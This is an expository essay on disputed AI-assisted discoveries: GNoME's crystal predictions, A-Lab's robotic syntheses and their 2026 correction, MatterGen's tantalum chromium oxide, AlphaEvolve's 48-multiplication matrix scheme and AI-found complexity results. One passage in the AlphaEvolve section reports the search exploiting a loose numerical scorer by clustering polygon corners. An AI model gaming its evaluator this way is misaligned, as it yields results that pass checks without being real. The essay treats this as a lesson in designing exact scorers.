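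Idealised predictions can still help a chemist decide what to try. Cheetham and Seshadri write that GNoME "delivers credible overall compositions", which gives them confidence in the approach. They expect the list contains some strikingly novel compounds they haven't found. They recommend building in simple chemical knowledge, such as the similarity of the rare earths, and comparing each prediction with known structures before calling it new.

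How misleading an idealised structure is depends on its use. For TbSmSeO2, the predicted composition and approximate dimensions of the crystal are probably right, but the ordered structure lacks the centre of inversion that the disordered one has. A crystal can produce a voltage when squeezed only if it lacks such a centre, so someone searching GNoME's list for crystals with this property would find many that appear to have it but don't.

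By December 2025, according to Chawla, critics were calling for the retraction of the GNoME paper. Kurlin, in April 2026, and Song and colleagues, in September 2026, mention a correction to the A-Lab paper but none to the GNoME paper. The published objections support correcting the GNoME paper more than retracting it. The duplicates should be removed from the list, and the count of new crystals should be much lower because of the known relatives and artificial ordering. None of the critics has shown that most of the predicted compositions are unstable.

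## The robot laboratory A-Lab, its disputed compounds and the correction of 2026

The most direct way to test a predicted crystal is to try to make it. Gerbrand Ceder, Yan Zeng and their team built A-Lab, a laboratory in Berkeley, California, to run such tests with robots. In November 2023, the month DeepMind announced GNoME, they reported that A-Lab had tried to make 58 compounds in 17 days and had made 41 new ones. Chemistry World (2024) reports that other chemists soon disputed this and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The journal *Nature* published a correction in January 2026. The team no longer claims that the compounds are new, but it stands by 36 of the syntheses.

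### How A-Lab chose and made its targets

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) took its targets from the Materials Project. The team started with crystals that the database marks as theoretical, meaning that the ICSD has no record of them, and kept those on the convex hull or less than 10 meV per atom above it. They used GNoME's data as a second source on stability. They excluded radioactive, very rare and toxic elements, along with any composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in a collection of recipes from more than 24,000 publications. This left 432 candidates, of which 146 were expected to be stable in air, and from these the team chose the ones whose ingredients were easy to get.

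A-Lab makes a compound by mixing simpler powders and heating them until they react. A model trained on 33,343 published recipes proposes up to five sets of ingredients for each target. For MgNi(PO3)4, it first chose the most common source of each element: magnesium oxide, nickel oxide and an ammonium phosphate. It then found a similar compound that chemists make from different ingredients, BaMg2(PO4)2, and adapted its recipe by replacing the barium ingredient with nickel oxide. A second model predicted a temperature for each recipe, and A-Lab used the rounded average, 900 °C.

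Robots weigh the powders, mix them with ethanol, dry the mixture and heat it for four hours. They grind the product and put it in an X-ray instrument for an eight-minute scan. If the target makes up no more than half of the product, a planning program searches for a better recipe. It avoids intermediate compounds so stable that little energy is left to drive the last step. The first recipes for CaFe2P2O9 produced iron phosphate and calcium phosphate, which would release only 8 meV per atom by combining into the target. Another mixture formed CaFe3P3O13 as an intermediate, which left 77 meV per atom for the last step, and the target made up 75% of the product.

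A-Lab failed to make seventeen of its targets, mostly because the reactions were too slow, but a few failures suggested errors in the predictions. Every attempt to make La5Mn5O16 produced LaMnO3, a well-known compound that DFT puts 120 meV per atom above the hull. The calculation had probably overestimated the energy of LaMnO3, which made La5Mn5O16 look stable by comparison.

### What an X-ray pattern can show

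A-Lab identified its products by powder X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter from every atom in a crystal, and at most angles the scattered waves cancel. At certain angles, the waves from successive layers of atoms arrive in step and produce a peak. The angles of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit. The heights of the peaks depend on which atoms sit where in that unit, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

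Chemists usually analyse the pattern by Rietveld refinement. They propose a structure, or several if the powder may be a mixture, and a program calculates the pattern it should produce. The program then adjusts details such as the dimensions of the repeating unit and the amount of each compound until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A good fit shows that the proposed structure is compatible with the data, but doesn't rule out structures that nobody tried.

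One of A-Lab's targets, Mg3NiO4, shows how a known disordered compound can be mistaken for a new ordered one. Its atoms are arranged as in rock salt, with metal and oxygen alternating in all three directions. In the predicted structure, nickel atoms occupy the corners of a cube and magnesium atoms the centres of its faces. Along each edge of the cube, layers with equal numbers of nickel and magnesium atoms therefore alternate with layers that have magnesium as their only metal. Both kinds of layer contain the same amount of oxygen. If the metals are disordered, with nickel and magnesium randomly sharing the same sites, all the layers have the same average composition.

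| Arrangement of the metals | Electrons on the two metal atoms in the first layer | Electrons on the two metal atoms in the second layer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 28 + 12 = 40 | 12 + 12 = 24 | 16 |
| Disordered | 32 on average | 32 on average | 0 |

At an angle of about 21.1°, the waves from neighbouring layers arrive exactly out of step. They cancel completely if the layers are the same, so the disordered crystal has no peak there. In the ordered crystal, part of the stronger wave remains and produces a small extra peak. The order also adds several weak peaks at higher angles, but the strong peaks are in the same places for both crystals.

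The extra peak at 21.1° is small because a peak's height depends on the square of the combined wave's amplitude. At the strongest peak, all the atoms in the repeating unit, with 96 electrons in total, scatter in step. Before a correction for the angle, the extra peak is therefore about (16/96)², or 1/36, as high. The correction makes it several times higher, and it should be visible in a good scan.

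Some kinds of order are much harder to detect. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, a difference of 1 instead of 16, so an extra peak of this kind would be 256 times weaker and would disappear in the noise.

A-Lab's software first used a neural network to recognise compounds in the pattern, then a second program to carry out the refinement. Szymanski and colleagues trained the second program on eight scans of a single compound, Li2MnO3, rewarding it for reducing the overall misfit between the two patterns. Overall misfit is a poor measure of whether a structure is ordered. A missing weak peak would refute the predicted structure but hardly changes the misfit, and slightly wrong peak shapes, which would not refute it, can change the misfit just as much.

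### The critique of 2024

Robert Palgrave posted objections online soon after the paper appeared, and Leslie Schoop then proposed a fuller analysis. Both also criticised GNoME's list. With their co-authors, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, they examined 43 compounds: A-Lab's 41 and two more that it had made with human help. In 36 of these, the target was supposed to make up more than half of the product. They found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36:

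| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the data very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit is not the one predicted | 8 |
| A disordered version is already known, and nothing in the data shows order | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

The A-Lab team's analysis of Mg3NiO4 contains the second and third errors. The measured pattern has no peak near 21.1°, so the metals are not ordered as predicted. The team's published structure file for this sample also has magnesium and nickel sharing sites, even though the team claimed to have made the predicted crystal.

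The size of the sample's repeating unit suggests that it was probably a disordered mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. Both oxides have the rock-salt structure, with cubic repeating units whose edges measure 4.214 ångström in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and they mix in any proportion. A-Lab's product measured 4.203 ångström, about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, as expected if a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel. The robots and their human helpers had therefore made the right composition, but chemists have studied this series of mixtures for years.

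In other samples, the evidence about order ranges from clear to nearly absent:

| Target | Effect of the predicted order on the pattern | Measured pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Zn3Ni4(SbO6)2 | A very strong peak at 17.9° | No strong peak there |
| Mg3MnNi3O8 | The peak at 18.4° rises from 33% to 59% of the highest peak | Much lower than the predicted order requires |
| MgV4Cu3O14 | An extra peak at 9.3° | Not measured, because the scan began at 10° |
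| MgTi2NiO6 | Very small changes in peak heights | Fits the known disordered compound |
| Sn2Sb2Pb4O13 | Very weak extra peaks | Fits the known disordered compound and some tin oxide |

The first two patterns are direct evidence against the predicted order. The last three don't show whether the crystal is ordered or disordered, and in such cases Leeman and colleagues prefer the explanation that uses a known compound. This is reasonable, because similar metals often mix and a team that claims a new crystal has to show that a known compound can't explain the data. Sn2Sb2Pb4O13 is related to the pigment Naples yellow, and the ancient Egyptians used versions of the pigment that contained tin.

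The very poor fits are a more basic problem. In the sample meant to be Ba2ZrSnO6, the published fit left several large peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with two unreacted ingredients and two known compounds. One of those compounds has the target's composition, but with zirconium and tin disordered, so A-Lab had apparently made some of the intended material, though it was only 21% of the sample.

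Leeman and colleagues accept that A-Lab made three compounds as predicted, but conclude that it discovered no new materials because all three were already in the literature. They put the success rate at 3 out of 58, or 5%, if compounds first published after the GNoME team copied its training data are counted, and at zero if they are not.

This conclusion is a sound judgement of what the A-Lab team had shown, but it is less certain as an account of what was in the crucibles. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs without knowing the instrument settings, and they don't regard their own fits as definitive. For some samples they matched peaks with known compounds but did no full refinement. The pattern expected for CaNi(PO3)4 is almost identical to that of the known compound Ni2(PO3)4, so the data can't show whether any calcium entered the crystal, which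 leaves the claim unsupported but not disproved. Leeman and colleagues add that chemists may still be able to make the ordered crystals by other recipes.

### An automated search for earlier reports

Widdowson and Kurlin (2025), in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, searched the ICSD for known relatives of the 43 compounds. Their method, which Kurlin's group has also used on GNoME's list, compares the distances between atoms and ignores the elements. On a desktop computer, it found a close match for every compound in a total of under 20 seconds. Two of the matches had the same composition as the corresponding A-Lab compounds, and many of the others differed in only one element.

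A match of this kind is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the compound is already known. For example, the match listed for Mg3NiO4 is Li3TaO4, which contains neither magnesium nor nickel but has its atoms in almost exactly the same places. Widdowson and Kurlin also found 42 of the 43 compounds in the Materials Project, as expected, because A-Lab had taken its targets from there.

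Their stronger result is a list of eight compounds that chemists had already made, with sources dating from 1964 to 2011. Leeman and colleagues had missed some of this history. They dated Y3In2Ga3O12 to 2022, but Widdowson and Kurlin traced it to 1964. They also thought nobody had reported a compound like Mn2VPO7, which Widdowson and Kurlin traced to 2000. A-Lab's filters should have removed such compounds, but they could only remove those on their lists. An earlier synthesis also makes it somewhat more plausible that A-Lab made the compound, since it shows the compound exists.

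### The team's reply and the correction

Ceder replied to Palgrave's first objections in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, Ceder presented additional data supporting the syntheses and had "no doubt" that a person could do a better refinement. Ceder wrote that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, not what people could do. This explanation fairly answers the complaint that the software's analysis was crude, but it doesn't defend the claim of 41 new compounds, which depended on that analysis.

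The formal correction came on January 19, 2026, more than two years after the paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) write that their claims of novelty "were subject to misinterpretation" and that they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials". They also removed Zn2Cr3FeO8, which had been in the training data by mistake and so was not new even to the platform. Leeman and colleagues had identified this sample as a disordered compound reported in 1970.

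The team also reanalysed the patterns by hand and looked for known compounds that could explain them, as the critics had said it should. Of the remaining 40 reported successes, it confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive, because known compounds could account for the same peaks.

| Count | Original paper | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made by A-Lab | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | – | 4 |
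| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |

Leeman and colleagues examined a different set of 36, which included the two compounds made with human help and left out seven in which the target was less than half of the product.

In the corrected paper, Szymanski and colleagues drop the claim that made it famous, that the compounds were new, but maintain that the robots usually made what the team asked for. They report that none of the 36 patterns can be fitted satisfactorily without the target. But they count a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered crystal or a partly disordered version of it. The most common objection, that the product was a known disordered compound, therefore no longer counts against success. The team had allowed disordered versions in some fits from the start, but these could support a claim of new compounds only if nobody had made them before.

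The confirmation is better evidence than the original analysis because people did the work and *Nature* had reviewers assess it, but it is still the team's analysis of its own scans. Some disagreements are also about what the powder contained, regardless of how success is defined. Leeman and colleagues explained the pattern of the supposed K2TiCr(PO4)3 as a mixture of a known potassium titanium phosphate and chromium oxide, neither of which is a version of the target.

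*Nature* thanks the correspondents who raised the problems, but the correction doesn't record whether they accept the new analysis. Their 2024 paper suggests that they would welcome the change on novelty but object to the definition of success. In it, they call treating ordered and disordered compounds as the same "untenable". The two can have different magnetic and electrical properties. The looser definition is more defensible if the goal is only to learn whether a composition reacts to form a single crystal phase.

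A-Lab is still running. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reported in mid-2026 that it works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. That speed applies to the experiments, but the team had to analyse results manually to find out which of A-Lab's 40 successes would hold up. Leeman and colleagues had warned that a robot laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one if people have to analyse every sample.

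### MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide

A similar dispute followed the first synthesis of a crystal proposed by Microsoft's MatterGen. In January 2025, its developers, Zeni and colleagues, reported that MatterGen had predicted a new hard compound, TaCr2O6, and that chemists had made it in disordered form. They wrote the product as Ta1/3Cr2/3O2 because tantalum and chromium shared the same sites. They acknowledged that disorder was a problem for such predictions but still presented the composition as new.

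Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the product was a known compound with slightly different proportions. Chemists first reported that compound, Ta1/2Cr1/2O2, in 1971 and determined its structure in 1972. The compound was in the reference data that MatterGen's developers used to check for novelty. The two published structures look different at first, but they match if one is turned by 90°. The oxygen positions then differ by less than the measurement uncertainty.

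Juelsholt also refitted Microsoft's X-ray data and got a different composition:

| | Share of tantalum among the metal atoms | Chromium oxide impurity, by weight |
|---|---|---|
| MatterGen's prediction | 33% | – |
| Zeni and colleagues' fit | 33% | 2% |
| Juelsholt's fit | 43% | 10% |
| Compound known since 1971 | 50% | – |

The two fits differ largely because of how they treat vibration. Atoms in a crystal always vibrate, which weakens the peaks, especially at high angles. In Zeni and colleagues' fit, the vibration was exactly zero, which is physically impossible. The program can compensate for such an error by changing the proportions of heavy tantalum and lighter chromium, so the composition can be wrong even when the calculated pattern looks good. On a standard measure of misfit, Juelsholt's fit scores 1.5, compared with 3.6 for Zeni and colleagues' fit.

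The overall proportions of the metals don't show which fit is right. With the impurity included, tantalum makes up about 36% of the metal atoms in the whole sample by Juelsholt's figures and about 32% by Zeni and colleagues' figures, both close to the target's 33%. The fits differ in how much of the chromium entered the crystal and how much remained as chromium oxide.

Juelsholt acknowledges that the new composition could be wrong too. The fit needed a correction for the X-ray instrument, whose details Zeni and colleagues had not described, and Juelsholt suggests measuring the sample again. The share of tantalum was 41% when the vibration was fixed at a much smaller value, so the result doesn't depend heavily on the value chosen.

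The objection to novelty doesn't depend on the exact composition. Tantalum and chromium form this structure in any proportion from pure chromium oxide, CrO2, up to about 65% tantalum. Nobody had reported the exact proportions that MatterGen predicted, but they fall within this known range. Zeni and colleagues measured a stiffness of 169 gigapascals, compared with 181 for the known compound, so the new composition apparently lacks the better properties that could have made it valuable.

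This single case doesn't show how often MatterGen repeats known compounds. Among the model's other published predictions, Juelsholt could identify only some iron-based oxides as probable versions of known disordered crystals, a match Zeni and colleagues had already suspected. Juelsholt did not contact them before publishing, so the paper includes no reply from Microsoft.

### Measurements that could separate the explanations

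An experiment settles a claim only if its result would differ under the rival explanation. When an ordered crystal and a disordered one produce the same pattern, a wrong identification passes the check as often as a right one. *T* then equals *F* in the formula for fallible checks, so the share of passes that are right is *p*, the share of identifications that were right before the experiment. A more precise fit to the same pattern can't raise that share.

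A better measurement would be simple for some of the disputed compounds. A scan of MgV4Cu3O14 that started a few degrees lower would include the peak at 9.3°. For CaNi(PO3)4, a chemist could measure how much calcium the crystal contains, but most such methods average over everything in the powder, so the sample must be nearly pure, and A-Lab's threshold of 50% purity is too low.

Other cases need neutrons, because X-rays hardly distinguish elements with similar numbers of electrons, such as nickel (28) and cobalt (27). Leeman and colleagues describe an earlier neutron study of a phosphate that contains both metals and is related to several of A-Lab's targets. It found that nickel slightly preferred the smaller of two sites, so the crystal was partly ordered.

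## AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications in 2025 and the question of what was new

A matrix multiplication scheme is much easier to check than a crystal, but it can be just as hard to tell whether it is new. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than two rounds of Strassen's method require. (Complex numbers have the form *x* + *yi*, where *i*² = −1.) The scheme is correct, but Shmuel Winograd had published a method with 48 multiplications in 1968, and in 2024 Igor Kaporin of the Russian Academy of Sciences had reported a method much closer to AlphaEvolve's.

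### Evolving the program that searches

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that can rewrite a whole file of code, where FunSearch changed only one short function:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it changes | One function of up to 10–20 lines, in Python | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to test a program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
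| Attempts by the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a stronger language model | None | Better results |

The user marks which parts of the code AlphaEvolve may change and supplies the scorer. As in FunSearch, each prompt contains earlier programs, but the language model outputs edits, each with a passage to find and its replacement. AlphaEvolve used two Gemini models, a fast one to generate many suggestions and a stronger one to generate occasional better ones.

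AlphaTensor had searched for multiplication schemes by choosing one product at a time. AlphaEvolve instead improved an optimiser, a program that adjusts all the coefficients of a scheme together. A 4×4 scheme with 48 products has 48 × 3 × 16 = 2,304 coefficients. The starting program gave them random values and measured how far the sum of the resulting terms was from the matrix multiplication tensor. It then reduced this error by repeatedly changing every coefficient slightly using gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network.

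In the example Novikov and colleagues published, AlphaEvolve reworked this optimiser in 15 rounds of edits. The new version adds random noise to the coefficients so that the search can escape a poor solution, and reduces the noise as the run goes on. It sometimes replaces coefficients with random values, and it penalises both very large coefficients and those far from a whole number or a half. The starting program already used complex numbers, so people, not AlphaEvolve, had extended the search to them.

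The scorer ran each optimiser from several random starting points on a set of matrix sizes. It recorded the fewest multiplications reached for each size and how many runs reached that number.

### Loose scorers and exact arithmetic

Gradient descent produces approximate numbers, so the scorer has to deal with small errors. Accepting them would be a mistake, because some things can be approximated as closely as one likes but never reached. For example,

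((*x* + *εy*)³ − *x*³) / 3*ε* = *x*²*y* + *εxy*² + *ε*²*y*³/3.

The two cubes on the left give almost exactly *x*²*y* when *ε* is tiny. No combination of two cubes gives it exactly, because such a combination is either a single cube or splits into three different factors, while *x*²*y* contains *x* twice. Matrix multiplication has the same problem. A search with too few products can keep getting closer to the right tensor while its coefficients grow without limit, and a scorer that tolerated small errors would wrongly count the result as a record.

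Novikov and colleagues therefore had the scorer round every coefficient to the nearest whole number or half before checking the scheme. The rounded scheme passes only if it satisfies all the correctness equations. Because of this rounding, the search misses any scheme that needs other coefficients, such as thirds or square roots.

Georgiev and colleagues at first used a looser check in one of their AlphaEvolve searches, which looked for polygons in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The scorer accepted distances that agreed to high numerical precision, and AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place. This works because, for example, each corner of a triangle can be replaced with a cluster of four corners, only 10⁻¹² across. Each of the 12 corners is then the same distance from all four corners in a neighbouring cluster, to about 12 decimal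 places.

Exact arithmetic closes this loophole. If the coordinates are fractions, a program can compare the squared distances without rounding, so even tiny differences count. Where exact values aren't practical, interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper limit for each number, and the scorer can count any uncertainty against the candidate.

A scorer can use the same principle to reject functions that dip below zero between test points. Suppose a function's slope never exceeds 10 and the test points are 0.001 apart. Every point is within 0.0005 of a test point, so the function can fall at most 0.005 below its value at the nearest test point. A scorer that requires a value of at least 0.005 at every test point can't pass a function that dips below zero. It may reject some good functions, but that only makes the search less efficient.

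### What the new scheme saves

AlphaEvolve lowered the record for 14 sizes of matrix product. For a 4×5 matrix times a 5×6 matrix, for example, the number of multiplications fell from 93 to 90. It only matched the records for 3×3 and 5×5 matrices. The 4×4 scheme attracted the most attention because the number it beat dated from 1969.

Applying the 48-multiplication method repeatedly to blocks gives an exponent of about 2.792, compared with 2.807 for Strassen's method. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five rounds take about 255 million multiplications, compared with 282 million using Strassen's method.

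That comparison assumes matrices of complex numbers. The scheme also gives the right answer for real matrices, but it turns their entries into complex numbers during the calculation. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. If every multiplication in the scheme requires three real ones, it needs fewer real multiplications than Strassen's method only after 54 rounds, on matrices with more than 10³² rows. The original scheme therefore had no practical use for real matrices.

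### Winograd's 48 multiplications

Winograd's method multiplies numbers in pairs that look wrong. Instead of computing *a*₁*b*₁ and *a*₂*b*₂ separately, it uses

*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ = (*a*₁ + *b*₂)(*a*₂ + *b*₁) − *a*₁*a*₂ − *b*₂*b*₁.

This replaces two multiplications with three, but two of the three can be reused. *a*₁*a*₂ depends only on the row of the first matrix, so the method can compute it once and use it for every entry in that row of the answer. *b*₂*b*₁ depends only on the column of the second matrix, so the method can reuse it for every entry in that column.

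Each entry of a 4×4 product is a sum of four terms, or two such pairs, so the count is:

| Products | Calculation | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed products for the entries | 16 entries × 2 pairs | 32 |
| Products within rows of the first matrix | 4 rows × 2 pairs | 8 |
| Products within columns of the second matrix | 4 columns × 2 pairs | 8 |
| Total | | 48 |

In 1970, Waksman reduced the number of multiplications to 46 for any arithmetic that allows division by 2. AlphaEvolve's 48 in 2025 was therefore not a record for multiplying a single pair of 4×4 matrices of real or complex numbers.

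Winograd's formula fails on blocks because expanding (*a*₁ + *b*₂)(*a*₂ + *b*₁) gives *b*₂*a*₂ instead of the required *a*₂*b*₂. These products are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices. For example, let *a*₁ and *b*₁ be zero, and let *a*₂ and *b*₂ be 2×2 blocks that are zero except for a 1 at the top right of *a*₂ and a 1 at the bottom left of *b*₂. The correct answer, *a*₂*b*₂, has a 1 at the top left, but Winograd's formula puts it at the bottom right.

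A programmer can still use Winograd's method for the last step, when the blocks have shrunk to single numbers, but using it only at that step doesn't improve the exponent. AlphaEvolve's scheme keeps the first matrix's entries on the left in every product, so it works on blocks of any size.

Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications exist, but say that these "cannot be applied recursively to multiplying larger matrices". Their main text is less clear. They write that finding an algorithm of rank below 49 "over any field with characteristic 0 was an open problem" for 56 years. (Fields of characteristic 0 include the rational, real and complex numbers.) This is true of tensor rank, since Winograd's method is not a decomposition of the tensor. But in the same paragraph they explain rank as the number of scalar multiplications, and by that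 definition Winograd had solved the problem before Strassen's paper appeared.

The abstract of the AlphaEvolve paper describes multiplying two complex 4×4 matrices with 48 scalar multiplications, without mentioning blocks, and claims "the first improvement, after 56 years, over Strassen's algorithm in this setting". Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), also calls Strassen's algorithm the one "previously known as the best in this setting", and it omits the footnote. Readers of either could reasonably conclude that nobody had ever used fewer than 49 multiplications.

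### Removing the complex numbers

The complex coefficients turned out to be unnecessary. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, give a version with only rational coefficients, which they first posted in June 2025. They obtained it by a change of basis. For any invertible matrices *X*, *Y* and *Z*,

(*XAY*⁻¹)(*YBZ*⁻¹) = *X*(*AB*)*Z*⁻¹.

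A scheme can therefore multiply the altered matrices and undo the alteration at the end. Since *X*, *Y* and *Z* are fixed, the scheme's coefficients can absorb them. Dumas and colleagues show that such a change of basis can put *i* into Strassen's scheme, which needs only whole numbers. Complex coefficients may come from the choice of basis, and a different choice removed them from AlphaEvolve's scheme.

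Dumas and colleagues found their change of basis by studying the scheme's symmetries and making educated guesses. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) gave a systematic test in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*. For each of the 48 products, they write the three lists of coefficients as matrices and multiply them to get a single matrix *M*. A change of basis turns every *M* into *XMX*⁻¹. If all the new coefficients are rational, each *XMX*⁻¹ stays the same when *i* is replaced by −*i*. If a bar marks that replacement, the matrix *S* = *X̄*⁻¹*X* then satisfies *SM* = *M̄S* for all 48 products, and *SS̄* = *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix.

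The first condition is a set of linear equations for *S*, which a computer can solve easily. If no suitable *S* exists, the scheme has no rational version in any basis. If one exists, Moran and colleagues show how to construct *X* from it. They guarantee the result only if *S* is unique up to a scale factor, as it was in every case they tried.

AlphaEvolve's scheme passes this test, but some of its coefficients are fractions in every basis. The trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the same for *M* and *XMX*⁻¹. If all the coefficients were whole numbers, the trace of every *M*, and of every product of two of them, would be a whole number. Moran and colleagues found two multiplications in the scheme whose *M* matrices have a product with trace 1/2.

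### Kaporin's scheme of 2024

The harder part of the priority dispute concerns Kaporin's 2024 paper, *Semi-analytical solution of brent equations*. It reported a scheme with 48 products for 4×4 matrices that, unlike Winograd's, is a decomposition of the tensor. The journal accepted the paper in July 2024, ten months before DeepMind's announcement. Kaporin rewrote the correctness equations to have several times fewer unknowns, then solved them numerically. The paper also reports 32 products for a 2×4 matrix times a 4×5 matrix, another result that Novikov and colleagues list as an improvement on the previous record.

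In the Russian text, *Численно-аналитическое решение уравнений Брента*, Kaporin cites a verification of the 4×4 scheme as "exact up to the floating point tolerance". This is strong evidence if the coefficients stay moderate, but it isn't an exact check, as the two cubes illustrate. Moran and colleagues nevertheless treat the scheme as valid, and prove that no change of basis can make its coefficients real, let alone rational. AlphaEvolve's scheme does have a rational version, so it can't be Kaporin's scheme in another basis.

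Kaporin probably deserves credit for first reporting a 48-product scheme that works on blocks, and AlphaEvolve for independently finding a different one with exact coefficients. This makes it hard to defend the claim by Novikov and colleagues that AlphaEvolve is "the first method to find a rank-48 algorithm" for complex 4×4 matrices. In a footnote, Dumas and colleagues mention an earlier similar result, presumably Kaporin's. Epoch AI still credits AlphaEvolve with the first such algorithm.

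### Fewer additions and smaller rounding errors

Later work has reduced the number of operations the scheme needs. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, 252 in total. Two rounds of Strassen's method take 214 operations and the standard method takes 112, so the new scheme is still the slowest of the three for a single pair of 4×4 matrices.

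On large matrices, the new scheme needs about 7.4 × *n*<sup>2.792</sup> operations, down from 10.8 × *n*<sup>2.792</sup> for a version by Dumas and colleagues. The best ordinary form of Strassen's method needs about 6 × *n*<sup>2.807</sup>, so the new scheme needs fewer operations only when the matrices have more than about a million rows. Both methods need fewer operations if the program first converts the matrices to a more convenient basis. The constants then fall to about 5.7 for the new scheme and 5 for Strassen's method, and the crossover falls to roughly 4,500 rows, not counting the conversion itself. The 2026 paper reports no measured gain in speed.

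Another version reduces rounding errors, which fast methods tend to magnify because they add and subtract large intermediate results. The University of Lille's online catalogue page *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* lists this version's constant as about 9.2, so it is somewhat slower.

### No scheme with 47 outside arithmetic modulo 2

In November 2026, the catalogue still listed 48 as the lowest known number of multiplications for 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic. Nobody appears to have found a scheme with 47 except in arithmetic modulo 2.

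The flip search, which quickly improved on some of AlphaTensor's schemes, can't start directly from the 48-multiplication scheme. A flip needs two products that share a factor. Agarwal (2026), in *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition*, checked every pair of products in an infinite family of rational versions of the scheme and found no shared factors, even up to scale. A search can get around this by temporarily adding products.

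Agarwal also proved that turning one rational version of the scheme into a scheme with 47 products, even with complex coefficients, requires replacing at least 13 of the 48. Replacing 12 can produce a different scheme of the same length, but not a shorter one. The proof doesn't show that 48 is the minimum, since a shorter scheme might have little in common with this one.

### AlphaEvolve and the exponent of matrix multiplication

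The 48-multiplication scheme was far from the record for very large matrices. That record is an upper bound on *ω*, the smallest exponent that any method can reach or approach. By 2025, mathematicians had shown that *ω* is below 2.371339, using methods that are useful only for astronomically large matrices.

In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the bound to 2.371177. An earlier theorem had turned the search for a better bound into an optimisation problem in which every permitted solution proves an upper limit on *ω*. The researchers first designed a new optimiser that could handle 7 million adjustable numbers instead of about 25,000. AlphaEvolve then refined it:

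| Step | Upper bound on *ω* |
|---|---|
| Previous record | 2.371339 |
| Optimiser designed by people | about 2.371242 |
| Optimiser refined by AlphaEvolve | 2.371177 |

AlphaEvolve therefore contributed about 40% of a very small gain. Dupont and colleagues also made sure numerical error couldn't produce a false record. One quantity in the problem has no formula, so they replaced it with an upper limit, which can only weaken the resulting bound on *ω*.

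The record lasted weeks. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI's collection of AI-generated mathematics included a bound on the exponent below 2.258 in late September and one of 9/4, or 2.25, on October 2. The second proof has a Lean version, but it gives "no competitive finite matrix size", according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026). The proof covered complex numbers, and mathematicians soon extended it to every field. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) explains the general result.

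On November 24, OpenAI released a proof, also formalised in Lean, that *ω* is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2, so the proof contradicted a much more widely held belief than AlphaEvolve's scheme had. The Lean statement covers programs that add, subtract and multiply, while the paper also allows division. Strassen had shown in 1973 that allowing division does not change the exponent over infinite fields.

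The exact exponent doesn't determine the fewest multiplications needed for 4×4 matrices. OpenAI's paper also gives a lower limit for *n*×*n* matrices of *n*<sup>9/4</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions, rounded up. For 4×4 matrices that is only 12, which doesn't rule out a scheme with 47.

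## Hardness assumptions refuted with AI in October and November 2026

A computer can check a matrix multiplication scheme by substituting its coefficients into a finite list of equations. No such calculation can show that a problem lacks a faster algorithm, because that claim covers every possible algorithm and inputs of every size. Computer scientists have proved few strong limits of this kind and assumed many more. In October 2026, algorithms found by AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted three of the most widely used assumptions. In November, OpenAI released a disproof of a well-known conjecture about polyhedra.

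### Why researchers built on unproved limits

The blog Computational Complexity (2018), by the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, explains why proofs of hardness are rare. One fast algorithm shows that a problem is easy, but showing that it is hard means ruling out infinitely many algorithms. Researchers therefore start from hardness assumptions, which are limits on speed that nobody has proved.

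One assumption can support many other results through reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B turns every instance of A into an instance of B. A fast algorithm for B would then also solve A quickly, so if A is hard, B must be hard too.

The most common starting point is 3-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses, each with up to three variables or their negations, and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. For example:

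(*x* or *y* or *z*) and (not *x* or not *y* or *z*) and (not *x* or *y* or not *z*)

Three variables allow eight combinations, and each of these clauses rules out exactly one. The first clause rules out the combination in which all three are false. Five combinations remain, so the answer is yes. A formula with all eight possible clauses of this kind would rule out every combination, so the answer would be no.

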